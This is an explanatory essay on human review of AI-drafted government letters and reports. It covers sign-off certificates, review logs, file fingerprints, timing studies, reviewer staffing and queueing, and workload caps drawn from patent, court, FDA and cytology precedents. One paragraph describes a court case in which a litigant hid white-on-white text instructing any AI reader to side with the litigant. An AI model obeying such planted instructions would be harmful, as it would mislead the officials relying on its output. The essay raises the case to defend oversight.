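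The US Administrative Procedure Act requires agency action to be "reasonable and reasonably explained", in the Supreme Court's words. An action fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be a difference of opinion. Judges may not substitute their judgement for the agency's, so the outcome depends heavily on how the agency explained its action.

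The judge said the health department was free to change its approach to preventing teenage pregnancy, but ruled against it for now because it had probably not justified the change. The doubtful studies were one of several weaknesses. Key terms were undefined, and the notices required "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works, even for grants that by law must replicate programmes already proven effective. Because the ruling is preliminary and rests on several weaknesses, it does not establish that invented citations alone would defeat a policy, but they do leave an agency with less evidence to show a court.

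The judge did not have to decide whether a person or a machine had written the notices. The reasons given for a decision are supposed to be the ones the body actually relied on, and the person who decides is supposed to be the one with the legal power to do so. An official who opens a finished letter, finds it persuasive and clicks "approve" may have met neither condition. If courts look only at the published explanation, however, an official who approves good reasons from an AI system faces no legal risk.

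The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal complaints body, sets rules for its own staff in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The policy compares AI support to a memorandum from a colleague who lacks the power to decide. The decision maker may rely on it to find and summarise information, but must be independently satisfied about the circumstances, personally consider the arguments of the people involved, and record how and why they used the power. Staff should not ask an AI system to recommend a decision. If a system produces a recommendation anyway, they should document that they considered the matter independently.

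The same policy forbids staff to use AI to generate any document for people outside the office, including decisions, although AI may suggest a structure or improvements. This is partly because recipients might doubt that anyone had thought about the matter independently, and because proofreaders often struggle to spot plausible errors. The rule is stricter than most offices would accept and binds only the Ombudsman's staff, but the conditions for decision makers are sensible for anyone who signs AI-drafted reasons.

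Ascher compares AI output to the work of junior staff, whose drafts senior officials have always signed. The comparison supports signing AI drafts up to a point. A junior colleague who drafts a refusal has usually weighed the case, and the manager can ask what persuaded them. When an AI system comes up with the reasons itself, possibly nobody has weighed the case. But if the caseworker had already found the income too high and asked only for a letter explaining that, the letter states the caseworker's actual reason. A manager who checks that reason against the file and agrees can fairly call it the office's own.

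Approval probably meets the duty if the approver has formed a view on the evidence, but not otherwise. To show this with little effort, the deciding official can write the main reason in a sentence or two before the AI system drafts anything, and the reviewer can compare the letter with that note. By contrast, West Midlands Police wrote its fullest account of the evidence eight days after the advice to exclude the fans. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessments. Asking an AI assistant for supporting material makes it quicker to gather such evidence.

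### A senior signature and a check by someone who knows

In South Africa and the West Midlands, the most senior leaders gave the approval. South Africa's Cabinet and President approved the AI policy before publication. A Cabinet member cannot practically look up 67 references and can reasonably assume that the department has done so. But Malatsi told Parliament that the department learned of the fabrications from the press, according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*.

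In the West Midlands, the commander who prepared the report had approval from the most senior level of the force. However, some of the material had never passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the event's intelligence commander took no part in preparing the report. Cooke found that the force had therefore not properly validated what it relied on. An intelligence officer might also have noticed sensitive material that the force should have removed from the report, which later leaked to the media.

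Ascher recommends extra review by senior staff when a mistake could do serious harm. Both cases suggest that seniority adds little accuracy unless the senior reader knows the subject or relies on a named person who has checked. These are only two cases, known because they failed, and nobody counts the errors that senior readers catch. Still, review by the intelligence unit would have been a better extra safeguard for the police report.

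The senior signature is still necessary where only a senior official has the legal authority to decide. An office should keep both that signature and the reviewer's, and have each person certify only what they did. It can also divide the checking. A careful clerk can look up references and compare dates with the file, so that subject experts can spend their limited time on whether the rules fit the case and what the draft leaves out.

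### A model certificate

A certificate for documents that need full sign-off could look like this:

1. This certificate covers version ___ of document ___ and no other. AI system used for the draft: ___.
2. I opened every source that the document cites or lists. Each one exists and supports the statement it accompanies. Checked by: ___.
3. I compared every name, date, amount and factual claim with these records: ___. Checked by: ___.
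4. The rules in the document applied on the date of the decision and fit these facts. I looked for anything that could change the outcome in ___, and the document deals with what I found. Checked by: ___.
5. I considered the case myself. The reasons in the document are the reasons for the decision, and I can explain and defend them. Approved by: ___.
6. Not checked, and why: ___.

Line 1 names the AI system because the people who check the draft should know how it was produced. Malatsi blamed the South African failure partly on "non-disclosure around the use of AI". Florida's Supreme Court, however, barred lower courts from requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in court filings, since the promise about accuracy applies however the lawyer produced the text. That makes sense between a court and an outside lawyer, but inside an office, a reviewer who knows that an AI system wrote the reference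 list will look at it differently.

Whether to also tell the public that AI was used is a separate choice. The US Interior Department's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster) says official content should include a disclosure line if AI generated or significantly influenced it.

Line 6 exists because an office with 60 hours of reviewers' time and 100 hours of drafts to review will sometimes send documents that nobody has fully checked. It lets a reviewer on a deadline record what was not checked, rather than delay the letter or sign a false statement. The approving official then decides whether to send the letter anyway. Managers can count the entries each month, and an official who is blamed later can show what the office did not give them time to do.

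Reviewers can fill in a form like this without doing the work. Blanks make that a little harder than tick boxes would, because the reviewer has to name the payslip or report they used, and someone else can later check the same record to see whether it matches.

### The log, and the version that leaves the building

Completed certificates can form the review log, the record of who checked what and when. Oregon's guidance suggests keeping, where appropriate, a log of reviewers and what they reviewed, with a process for auditing it if the use calls for one. For many uses it accepts an ordinary approval, such as sending the document or closing a ticket. For a refusal letter, however, a record that someone pressed "send" does little to show an auditor whether anyone looked at the payslips.

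Reviewers should fill in the log as they work. The force's understanding of the Amsterdam match depended partly on a video call with Dutch police that nobody recorded. The officer who took part made handwritten notes, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Cooke's inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said, and also found that officers had written up key matters long after the event.

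For documents that need full sign-off, the office should keep the AI system's first draft, the prompt and the source files with the certificate. Comparing the first draft with the final one shows what the reviewer changed. Ascher would have reviewers see the prompt because it can explain a one-sided draft. McMaster warns that prompts and outputs can fall under freedom of information requests, so the prompt may also become public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman does not normally require staff to keep temporary material such as AI summaries, which is reasonable for background reading but too loose for a summary used to decide a case.

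The files matter because the AI system may have read something that the reviewer could not see. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Connecticut case in which a litigant hid tiny white text on a white background in court filings, instructing any AI system that read them to agree with the litigant's position. The court was not using AI, so the instruction had no effect. A housing applicant could do the same in a letter, and the reviewer would see nothing unusual.

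These records don't help if the office sends the wrong file. In the JMOR case, the Florida court held that submitting the wrong draft of a petition did not excuse a lawyer's failure to verify its citations, and referred the lawyer to the state bar for possible discipline. The lawyer promised to confirm before future filings that the draft was the correct one. Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, would instead tie approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible.

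The Ombudsman's policy supports Hopkins on this, because it ranks the ways of controlling AI risks and puts telling staff what to do last, behind training and behind technical controls that prevent the problem. A technical control is fairly simple here. When the official approves a letter, the document system computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file's entire contents. Changing even one character changes the code, and the system refuses to send any file whose code doesn't match the one on the certificate.

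Any edit after approval cancels the approval, even a small improvement by the manager. The system can mark the changed passages so that the reviewer needs to check only those and whatever depends on them. For example, a new decision date usually means a new appeal deadline.

Corrections made by the AI system need more care. The same instruction can produce different text each time, so a caseworker who asks the system to fix one date may get back a letter with other sentences changed. Typing the correction by hand is safer. If the office sends its letters as PDFs, it should take the fingerprint from the PDF, since converting a file changes its fingerprint even when every word stays the same.

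## How long a real check takes

A reviewer can sign the certificate honestly only if they had time to do the checks it describes, so the housing office needs to know how long those checks take. For a refusal letter, a reviewer might need seven minutes to compare the names, dates and amounts with the payslips, four to confirm the income limit and the appeal deadline, seven to search the application for anything that could change the outcome, and two to fill in the certificate. At 20 minutes a letter, the office would need 100 hours a week to check 300 letters. If each letter actually takes 35 minutes, it needs 175 hours.

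The office can't work out how long a check takes from the time that AI saves on drafting. Suppose a caseworker used to spend 45 minutes on a refusal letter, most of it going back through the file, and now gets a draft in five. The office records a saving of 40 minutes. If the check takes 20 minutes, the real saving is 20, and if the check takes 40, there is no saving. Drafting times also don't reflect how much longer some cases take to check. An AI system needs about a minute to write to either an applicant with one payslip or a self-employed applicant with a year of invoices, but the reviewer needs far longer for the invoices.

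### What the asylum pilots timed and what they left out

In the UK asylum pilots, the Home Office tested its summary tool in two eight-week phases. In the first, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The reported saving of 23 minutes a case, or 32%, leaves out the hours that specialists spent reading every summary beforehand, for which the ministry gave no figure.

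The specialists removed 9% of the summaries, and those cases went ahead in the usual way, so the tool saved no time on them. It saved 23 minutes on each of the rest, an average of about 21 minutes across all the summaries it produced. If the specialists spent longer than that checking each summary, the pilot used more staff time than it saved. To notice a missing fact, a specialist has to read the transcript, which took officials without the tool about 72 minutes. At that pace, checking would have taken about 50 minutes more per case than the tool saved. The specialists may have been much quicker, since they did not also have to decide the claim, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether they were.

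The minister, Alex Norris, listed both the 9% and the 23% under "Error Rates" in an answer to Parliament on 20 April 2026, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. The 9% is close to an error rate, but the 23% is the share of surveyed users who were not fully confident in summaries that specialists had already passed. The share of those summaries that contained mistakes could be higher or lower. The ministry discarded a second survey because only six people answered.

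When the tool went into live use a week later, Norris said in another answer, also on Parallel Parliament, that quality checkers ask whether officials considered all the documents submitted with a claim. Norris gave no minimum reading time and no figures for checking in live use. The duty to read all the evidence is hard to reconcile with the 23-minute saving, because officials can save that time only if the summary helps them read faster or if they skip part of the transcript. Pilot users said that the summary refreshed their memory and showed them the basis of the claim, which supports the first explanation, but the time logs are consistent with either.

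An average time may also be too short for the cases that need checking most. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by a British digital rights campaign, points out that nobody outside the ministry knows how the defective summaries were distributed by nationality, language or complexity. If they cluster in long interviews held through an interpreter, a checking time based on the typical case will not be enough for those interviews.

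In the ministry's other pilot, officials used a tool that searches and summarises policy on applicants' home countries. They saved 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. This figure is more useful because it probably includes the time they spent checking, since they had to open the full policy document as well as the tool's summary. An office should time the whole job in this way, from request to approved document, to measure the saving. It would still have to find out how many mistakes get through.

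### Running a timing study

An office can measure both at once, starting with a sample of real, uncorrected drafts. It should choose them by a fixed rule, such as every tenth draft, because staff who pick examples tend to remember the striking ones. The sample also needs enough awkward cases, such as self-employed applicants and large families, to show whether the time allowed is adequate for them.

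The office then needs a list of the errors in those drafts, made independently of the reviewers it will test. Two experienced caseworkers go through each file separately, without AI or a time limit. Before looking at the draft, each writes down what a correct letter would have to say. Each then lists the draft's errors and marks those that could cost the household money or a right. A third person settles disagreements. This process, called independent adjudication, is the expensive part of the study.

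The two lists also give a rough estimate of how many errors both caseworkers missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24. The lists together contain 23 different errors, so both caseworkers probably missed about one. Biologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The formula assumes that the two people miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook omissions, the true total is higher.

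Next, reviewers check the drafts under different time allowances, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes. The office randomly assigns drafts and time allowances to reviewers, and no reviewer sees the same draft twice. Logs of ordinary work would be misleading, though easier to collect, because reviewers spend longer on difficult letters, which also contain more mistakes, so the extra time could look useless. The time allowance should cover the whole check, including finding the documents and filling in the certificate. The office should also count false alarms, since hurried reviewers may send back correct letters.

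Here is an invented set of results, scaled to a week of 300 letters that contain 30 serious errors:

| Minutes per letter | Reviewer hours | Serious errors found | Hours for each additional error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 15 | 2 |
| 20 | 100 | 24 | 6 |
| 40 | 200 | 27 | 33 |

In the first five minutes, a reviewer does little more than read the letter and open the file. The next five are the most productive, because the reviewer can now compare the two. Cutting the allowance from ten minutes to five therefore halves the review time but misses four-fifths of the errors a reviewer would have found. Beyond 20 minutes, each further error takes 33 hours to find. That might be reasonable if the error would make a family lose its home, but it is hard to justify for a small overpayment.

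If reviewers find 24 of 30 errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. To distinguish 80% from 90% reliably, the office would need roughly 200 errors at each time allowance, which means 2,000 letters if one letter in ten contains an error. It would need fewer letters if several reviewers checked each faulty draft, and fewer still if it planted known mistakes. A small office could also pool its drafts with those of other offices that use the same tool, or settle for a less precise answer, such as whether reviewers find clearly more errors in 20 minutes than in ten.

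### What reviewers let through when time is short

No public body seems to have published a curve like this for AI-drafted letters, but there is good evidence on what happens when officials get less time to check other people's work. Most of it comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group but not another.

The closest parallel is patent examination at the US Patent and Trademark Office. An examiner reads an application, searches for earlier inventions that show the claimed one is obvious or not new, and must grant the patent unless they can give a reason to refuse. A reviewer with an AI draft is in a similar position, since the letter goes out if they find nothing wrong. The office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application, and roughly 10 to 15% fewer with each promotion. For an invention in artificial intelligence, a junior examiner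 had 45.1 hours and a senior one 23.4. For compound tools, a much simpler field, they had 19.7 and 10.2.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared examiners with their own earlier records, so the result can't simply reflect lenient people staying in the job longer. They could also separate the effects of promotion and experience, because some pay rises leave examiners' hours unchanged.

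With fewer hours, examiners searched less, refused fewer applications on the basis of earlier inventions, and granted more patents. In a revised version of their paper, Frakes and Wasserman add that the extra patents were below average in quality. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), senior examiners had a 29% higher grant rate than junior ones, and the two researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

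Nobody re-examined the applications, so the claim that the extra grants were mistakes depends on the assumption that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. The last promotions in the study also let examiners sign decisions without a supervisor, which could explain some of the change at those levels but not at earlier ones.

The effect should run in the same direction for AI drafts, but its size may differ, because examiners work for hours on one application and a reviewer has minutes. The clearest drop was in refusals for obviousness, which take the longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. The nearest equivalent in checking a refusal letter is finding an omission, such as the disabled child, which requires reading the application alongside the list of exceptions. A timing study should therefore count omissions separately. Otherwise, reviewers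 with ten minutes could find nearly every wrong date and hardly any missing exceptions, and still have a respectable average. Old figures also call for caution, since the Patent Office's time allotments had hardly changed since 1976.

An increase in one kind of work can also weaken scrutiny of another. In 2002 the US Justice Department set out to clear a backlog of some 56,000 deportation cases, and many of the people it ruled against went to the federal appeals courts. The Second Circuit in New York and the Ninth Circuit in the west received most of the new cases, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) examined the same courts' civil appeals, which were unrelated to deportation and did not increase.

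Three years into the surge, both courts were reversing trial judges in civil cases about 4 percentage points less often than Huang's comparison predicted. Before the surge, the Second Circuit had reversed in about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth in 13%, so the drop was equal to roughly a third of their earlier reversals. The rate in the other circuits stayed steady. The Second Circuit's reversals also fell in the late 1990s, when five of its 13 seats were empty, and recovered once the Senate filled four of them. A change in legal doctrine could hardly explain such a quick fall and recovery.

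The same thing could happen in any office whose reviewers handle several kinds of document. If the head of the housing department starts commissioning AI-drafted briefings every day, the checks on refusal letters may become less thorough even if the number of refusals stays the same. The certificates would look the same. Complaints might not reveal the change either. The number of civil appeals in Huang's two courts fell at the same gentle rate as elsewhere, which suggests that few people noticed their chances had worsened.

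Huang warns against applying the 4-point drop in reversals to other surges, and the data can't show whether the reversals that didn't happen would have been correct. An overloaded appeals court may be acting sensibly when it defers to a trial judge, because the trial judge heard the evidence. That reason doesn't apply to a reviewer who defers to an AI draft, unless a caseworker has already weighed the case.

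### Deadlines, and the value of extra staff

A fixed deadline can cause problems even when reviewers have plenty of time overall. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for deciding on new drugs, at first 12 months for most drugs and six for the most urgent. The agency risked losing income from drug companies' fees if it missed them, and approvals began to bunch just before the deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) compared the later safety records of 337 drugs. Compared with the other drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

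These estimates are imprecise, because few drugs get into such trouble. Judging by its standard error, the figure for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to more than 30. The raw counts from a 2008 study by Carpenter and two other researchers are easier to interpret. Of 97 drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% had severe safety problems, against 3% of 216 others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*. FDA officials disputed that study. Neither study rules out that troublesome drugs are simply more likely to be undecided when the deadline arrives.

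Some of the comparison drugs had shorter reviews than the ones approved at the deadline, so a lack of total time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the agency hurried the last steps, such as wording the safety label and meeting with outside advisers. Their evidence is preliminary, but the same could plausibly happen with letters. A reviewer who checks names and dates first and exceptions last will cut short the search for exceptions when time runs out. If a law sets a deadline for replying to applicants, the timing study should include the afternoons just before it, because a study done on quiet mornings will overstate what reviewers catch.

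Germany's federal employment agency gave its staff more time for each client. In 2007 it placed 490 additional caseworkers in 14 of its 779 local offices, so each caseworker there had about 40 benefit recipients, compared with about 100 elsewhere. Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2016), in *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?*, found that the share of unemployed clients who moved into regular jobs each month rose by 11 to 15%. Even after the extra salaries, the offices' spending on benefits fell by around 3.4%.

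The agency did not choose the 14 offices at random, although their results had moved in parallel with those of other offices for the previous two years. The offices also accepted new performance targets and assigned more staff to finding vacancies, so the lower caseload may not explain all of the improvement. This is the weakest of the four studies as a guide to checking documents, because the caseworkers were helping people find work rather than looking for mistakes, and part of the improvement may have come from imposing more sanctions on clients. It is more relevant to the budget. A finance director who compares reviewers' salaries only with the drafting time saved leaves out the cost of wrong letters, such as appeals, repeated decisions and repayments. Few offices know that cost, and the errors listed in a timing study are a good starting point for estimating it.

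### The software company that doubled its output

The best evidence against worrying about review capacity comes from software. Developers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the changes got larger. The share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. A housing office might conclude that it can double its letters without hiring any reviewers.

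However, the company's reviewers had changed how they worked. The volume of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. The steady reversal rate could mean that much of the human review had added little, that the AI reviewers made up for the decline in human review, or that the damage has not surfaced yet. The researchers say their measures miss some defects and long-term problems in the code, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

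Other evidence suggests a wider decline in reviewers' attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers at least 54,000 accepted code changes per quarter, found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell over time, even on changes with no trace of AI use. The decline resembles what happened to civil appeals in Huang's two courts, although the figure could also have fallen because changes got longer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, whose code is public, 79% of the accepted changes that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

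The company's result is less reassuring for official letters, because faulty software is often easier to notice. When a bad change stops a page from loading, a customer complains and a developer reverses the change. A letter with the wrong income limit looks like any other letter, and the mistake is found only if the household suspects something, finds the rule and appeals. The number of successful appeals could therefore stay low while wrong refusals double. To learn whether faster drafting has done any harm, the housing office would have to take a random sample of letters it has already sent and decide those cases again from the files.

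He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Some of that was waiting time, and the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the researchers could not measure, so the finding doesn't show that each check took 20% more work. But an office that knows how long its reviewers need for a colleague's letter should time AI drafts separately rather than assume they take the same time.

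## How many reviewers are needed, and where to set the workload limit

Once an office has timed its checks, it can calculate how many reviewers it needs. Every draft gets its full check only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of drafts, L is the time per check and C is the review capacity, measured in the hours that qualified reviewers have available (Naito 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). This condition holds whenever the coverage ratio is at least 1.

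The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The weak point is the workload limit, L, because an office that has never timed its reviewers can set it to whatever value satisfies the condition.

### One office, worked through

A hypothetical benefits office sends 12,000 AI-drafted decision letters a month and allows 20 minutes per check, based on a timing study. These numbers are illustrative, and a real office should substitute its own. The review load is 12,000 × 20 minutes, or 4,000 hours a month.

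After leave, sickness and training, a full-time reviewer might work 18 days a month and spend about six hours of each day checking, or roughly 110 hours a month. To cover 4,000 hours of checking a month, the office therefore needs 4,000 ÷ 110 = 36.4 reviewers, rounded up to 37. Dividing by the 160 paid hours in a month would give 25, which is too few.

With 37 reviewers, the office has 70 spare hours a month, less than one reviewer's monthly checking time. If one of them resigns, capacity falls to 3,960 hours and a backlog grows by 120 letters a month until a successor is ready. If the office instead plans for reviewers to be busy 85% of their checking time, it needs 43. That team could lose six people, or receive 18% more letters, and still give each letter 20 minutes.

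The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the time per check. Each extra minute adds 200 hours of work a month, or almost two more reviewers. At 25 minutes the office would need 46 people with hardly any slack, which is a good reason to pay for a careful timing study before recruiting anyone.

The office also has to repeat the calculation for every group whose time is scarce. Suppose 600 of the 12,000 letters go to self-employed applicants and take 45 minutes each, and only three reviewers know the rules on business income. Those letters take 450 hours and the three reviewers have 330, so their coverage ratio is 0.73 even if the office has plenty of staff overall. If the managers who sign the letters spend two minutes on each, they need 400 hours a month, which is the work of nearly four people.

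### What 25 reviewers miss

If the office hires 25 reviewers, they will have 2,750 hours for 4,000 hours of work, a coverage ratio of 0.69. If they check every letter, they will have 13.75 minutes for each.

To estimate the damage, the office needs a curve that relates checking time to missed errors. Suppose that 5% of letters contain an error, and that reviewers miss all of these errors if they spend no time checking and 20% if they spend 20 minutes per letter. If misses fall exponentially in between, every 8.6 minutes of checking per letter halves the share of errors missed.

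| | 20 minutes per letter | 25 reviewers | 25 reviewers, volume doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters a month | 12,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Minutes per letter | 20 | 13.75 | 6.9 |
| Letters with an error | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Errors found | 480 | 402 | 510 |
| Errors missed | 120 | 198 | 690 |

Cutting the time by about a third raises missed errors by about two-thirds. If the volume also doubles, missed errors more than triple, because there are twice as many faulty letters and reviewers miss a larger share of them.

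Managers would probably not notice, because, as Naito points out, an institution observes only the errors its reviewers detect. In this office the number of detected errors goes from 480 to 402 to 510, so a manager who tracks corrections would see a dip and a recovery.

The exponential curve probably overestimates how many errors short checks catch, because it treats the first minutes as the most productive. In the housing office's invented timing study, reviewers needed most of the first five minutes to read the letter and open the file. If this office's reviewers followed that pattern, they would miss about 230 errors a month with 13.75 minutes per check, and about 900 after the volume doubled.

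Hiring can fix a shortage like this one, but it works less well if the load keeps growing. Naito proves that if load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity by a constant amount, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays that point by 2.6 years. At that rate, the 43-person team would run out of spare capacity in less than eight months without more hiring.

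Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit material, such as patent applications and court filings, and would cap the load that reviewers must accept. In a benefits office, by contrast, the number of applicants largely determines the number of letters. But applicants who use AI may send in longer files, and each check would then take longer even if the number of letters stayed the same.

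### Why 95% busy is much worse than 85%

The 43-person plan deliberately leaves 15% of checking time unfilled, which a finance director may see as waste. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why it isn't. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply it to work that an AI system drafts and people check. If letters arrive at random and a reviewer takes them one at a time, the average wait before a check begins is:

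wait = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 + v) ÷ 2] × t

Here b is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and t is the average time per check. The unevenness of checking times, v, is their variance divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every check takes equally long, and about 1 if checking times typically differ from the average by as much as the average itself.

The factor b ÷ (1 − b) is 5.7 for a reviewer who is busy 85% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. If the office raises the workload from 85% to 95%, it gets 12% more letters from each reviewer, but letters wait more than three times as long on average. When several letters arrive together, a reviewer can clear the backlog only in spare time, which falls from 15% to 5%. At 100%, the reviewer has no spare time and the queue keeps growing.

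For a single specialist whose checks average 20 minutes, with v at 1, the average wait is just under two working hours at 85% and more than six at 95%. Waits are much shorter in a large team that shares one queue, because a reviewer becomes free more often. Bartolucci and Vivo treat a whole team as one very fast reviewer, which implies that letters in a team of 40 would wait less than ten minutes even at 95%. Slack for random arrivals therefore matters most in small groups, such as the three reviewers who know the rules on business income. The larger team needs slack mainly for resignations and busy months. Real offices also get work in bursts, for example when all awards come up for renewal in April, which lengthens the wait further.

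### Why reviewers in a queue check less

The formula takes the time per check as given, but people under pressure shorten it. Bartolucci and Vivo model this as a choice. A reviewer glances at a draft, notices warning signs such as a vague citation or a missing calculation, and estimates the chance that it contains an error. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of making everyone else in the queue wait. This gives a threshold:

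threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (checking skill × harm from a missed error)

The reviewer passes drafts without checking them if their estimated risk is below a threshold. Above the threshold, review time increases slowly with estimated risk. When the queue lengthens, reviewer time becomes scarcer, so the threshold rises and the drafts that are still checked get less time.

In one calculation, with assumed values, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common. The extra checking lengthened the queue, and the threshold for checking a draft rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers would then pass drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of error, just when more drafts deserved a check.

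Reviewers in this model respond sensibly to the queue, rather than being lazy or too trusting of the AI, so warnings about automation bias would change little while the queue stays the same. The model is not based on data, but the studies of patent examiners and appeals courts found the same tendency. It is optimistic in assuming that risky drafts tend to look risky. A refusal letter that leaves out a disabled child reads as smoothly as a correct one, and would be among the first to go unchecked.

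Managers influence how much weight reviewers give to errors and to the time checking takes. If reviewers hear about the backlog every morning and about wrong letters twice a year, they will act as if errors did little harm. A workload limit reduces the pressure to save time, because a reviewer with a fixed number of letters for the day and a minimum time to spend checking them gains nothing by skimming.

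### When AI drafting relieves the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI drafting helps an overloaded office only if the time for checking, plus the expected time for repairing errors that slip through, is less than the time the same work takes by hand. The AI system's writing speed does not affect this condition.

In the benefits office, suppose a caseworker needs 45 minutes to write a letter without AI. With AI, the caseworker spends five minutes preparing the request and a reviewer spends 20 minutes checking the draft. If 5% of drafts contain an error and reviewers miss a fifth of those errors, one letter in a hundred goes out wrong. If each of those leads to an appeal that takes five hours, appeals add an average of three minutes per letter. The total is 28 minutes, well below 45. For a fair comparison, the office should also add the time spent correcting letters written without AI to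 the 45 minutes, since some of those contain errors too.

An office that uses AI for only a few letters may still see its backlog grow. Suppose 60 people draft and check all the letters and have 6,600 hours a month in total. Writing every letter by hand would take 9,000 hours, while the AI route would take 5,600, at 28 minutes a letter. The office would need to use the AI route for at least 71% of its letters to stop the backlog growing.

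If the office used the same sum to choose the length of the check, it would choose almost no check, because the sum counts only staff time. With no checking, 600 wrong letters a month at five hours each average 15 minutes across all letters, and the total falls from 28 minutes a letter to 20. Actual staff time would be lower still, because many households never appeal. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the AI route looks more efficient than it is if errors land on customers or other departments. An office can use the condition to judge whether AI drafting will relieve its queue, but it has to base the length of the check on the errors that reviewers find in a timing study.

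Letters may wait longer even when AI saves time on average. Most AI drafts need only a short check, but a few need long repairs, and this unevenness raises v in the waiting-time formula. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual work that takes an hour per task, with little variation, and AI-assisted work that averages 51 minutes but occasionally takes much longer because of repairs. The AI route has the longer queue if the manual team would be busy less than about 76% of the time. When the manual team would be busy half the time, their formula gives average waits of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. At 90%, the waits are about five hours by hand and three with AI. AI drafting will therefore probably shorten the queue in a very busy office, but may lengthen it in one that was keeping up.

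### The 100-slide rule

The closest legal precedent for a daily limit on checking comes from cervical cancer screening in the United States. Cytotechnologists examine cells from Pap tests under a microscope to find the few abnormal slides. A reviewer does a similar job when looking for 600 wrong letters among 12,000.

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on cut-rate "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Before Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Rules under the amendments cap each screener's workload.

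Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours, and someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. A supervisor sets each screener's personal limit based on performance and reassesses it at least every six months. The rule also states that the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target" (quoted in Roberson's 2012 comments to a federal advisory committee).

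Machines complicated the count. From 2003 laboratories could buy devices that scan a slide and direct the screener to the areas most likely to matter. If those areas look normal, the screener stops there, and otherwise examines the whole slide. The first device came with a limit of 200 slides a day and the second, in 2008, with 170, according to Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*. Laboratories counted differently, and many were not setting personal limits at all, as FDA (2010) noted in a safety notice that settled the method:

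- a partial, machine-guided look counts as half a slide
- a full look counts as one slide
- a partial look followed by a full one counts as one and a half

The total still may not exceed 100. Eight hours divided by 100 is 4.8 minutes, so the three kinds of look get 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes. Both looks should count because the screener has already spent time on the partial one. Some in the profession disagree. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed, saw some merit in counting the two looks as one slide, because the screener already has an impression of it.

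In January 2024, the FDA applied the same count to a newer AI tool, which picks out suspicious cells and shows them to the screener as a gallery of images. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* counts each such review as half a slide, so a screener may do up to 200 a day. The evidence that the tool helps is fairly good. Judged against an expert panel's diagnoses, screening teams using it graded 18.5% of the high-grade and cancerous slides too low, compared with 26% for teams using only a microscope. But they raised more false alarms on normal slides, 3.3% compared with 1.8%.

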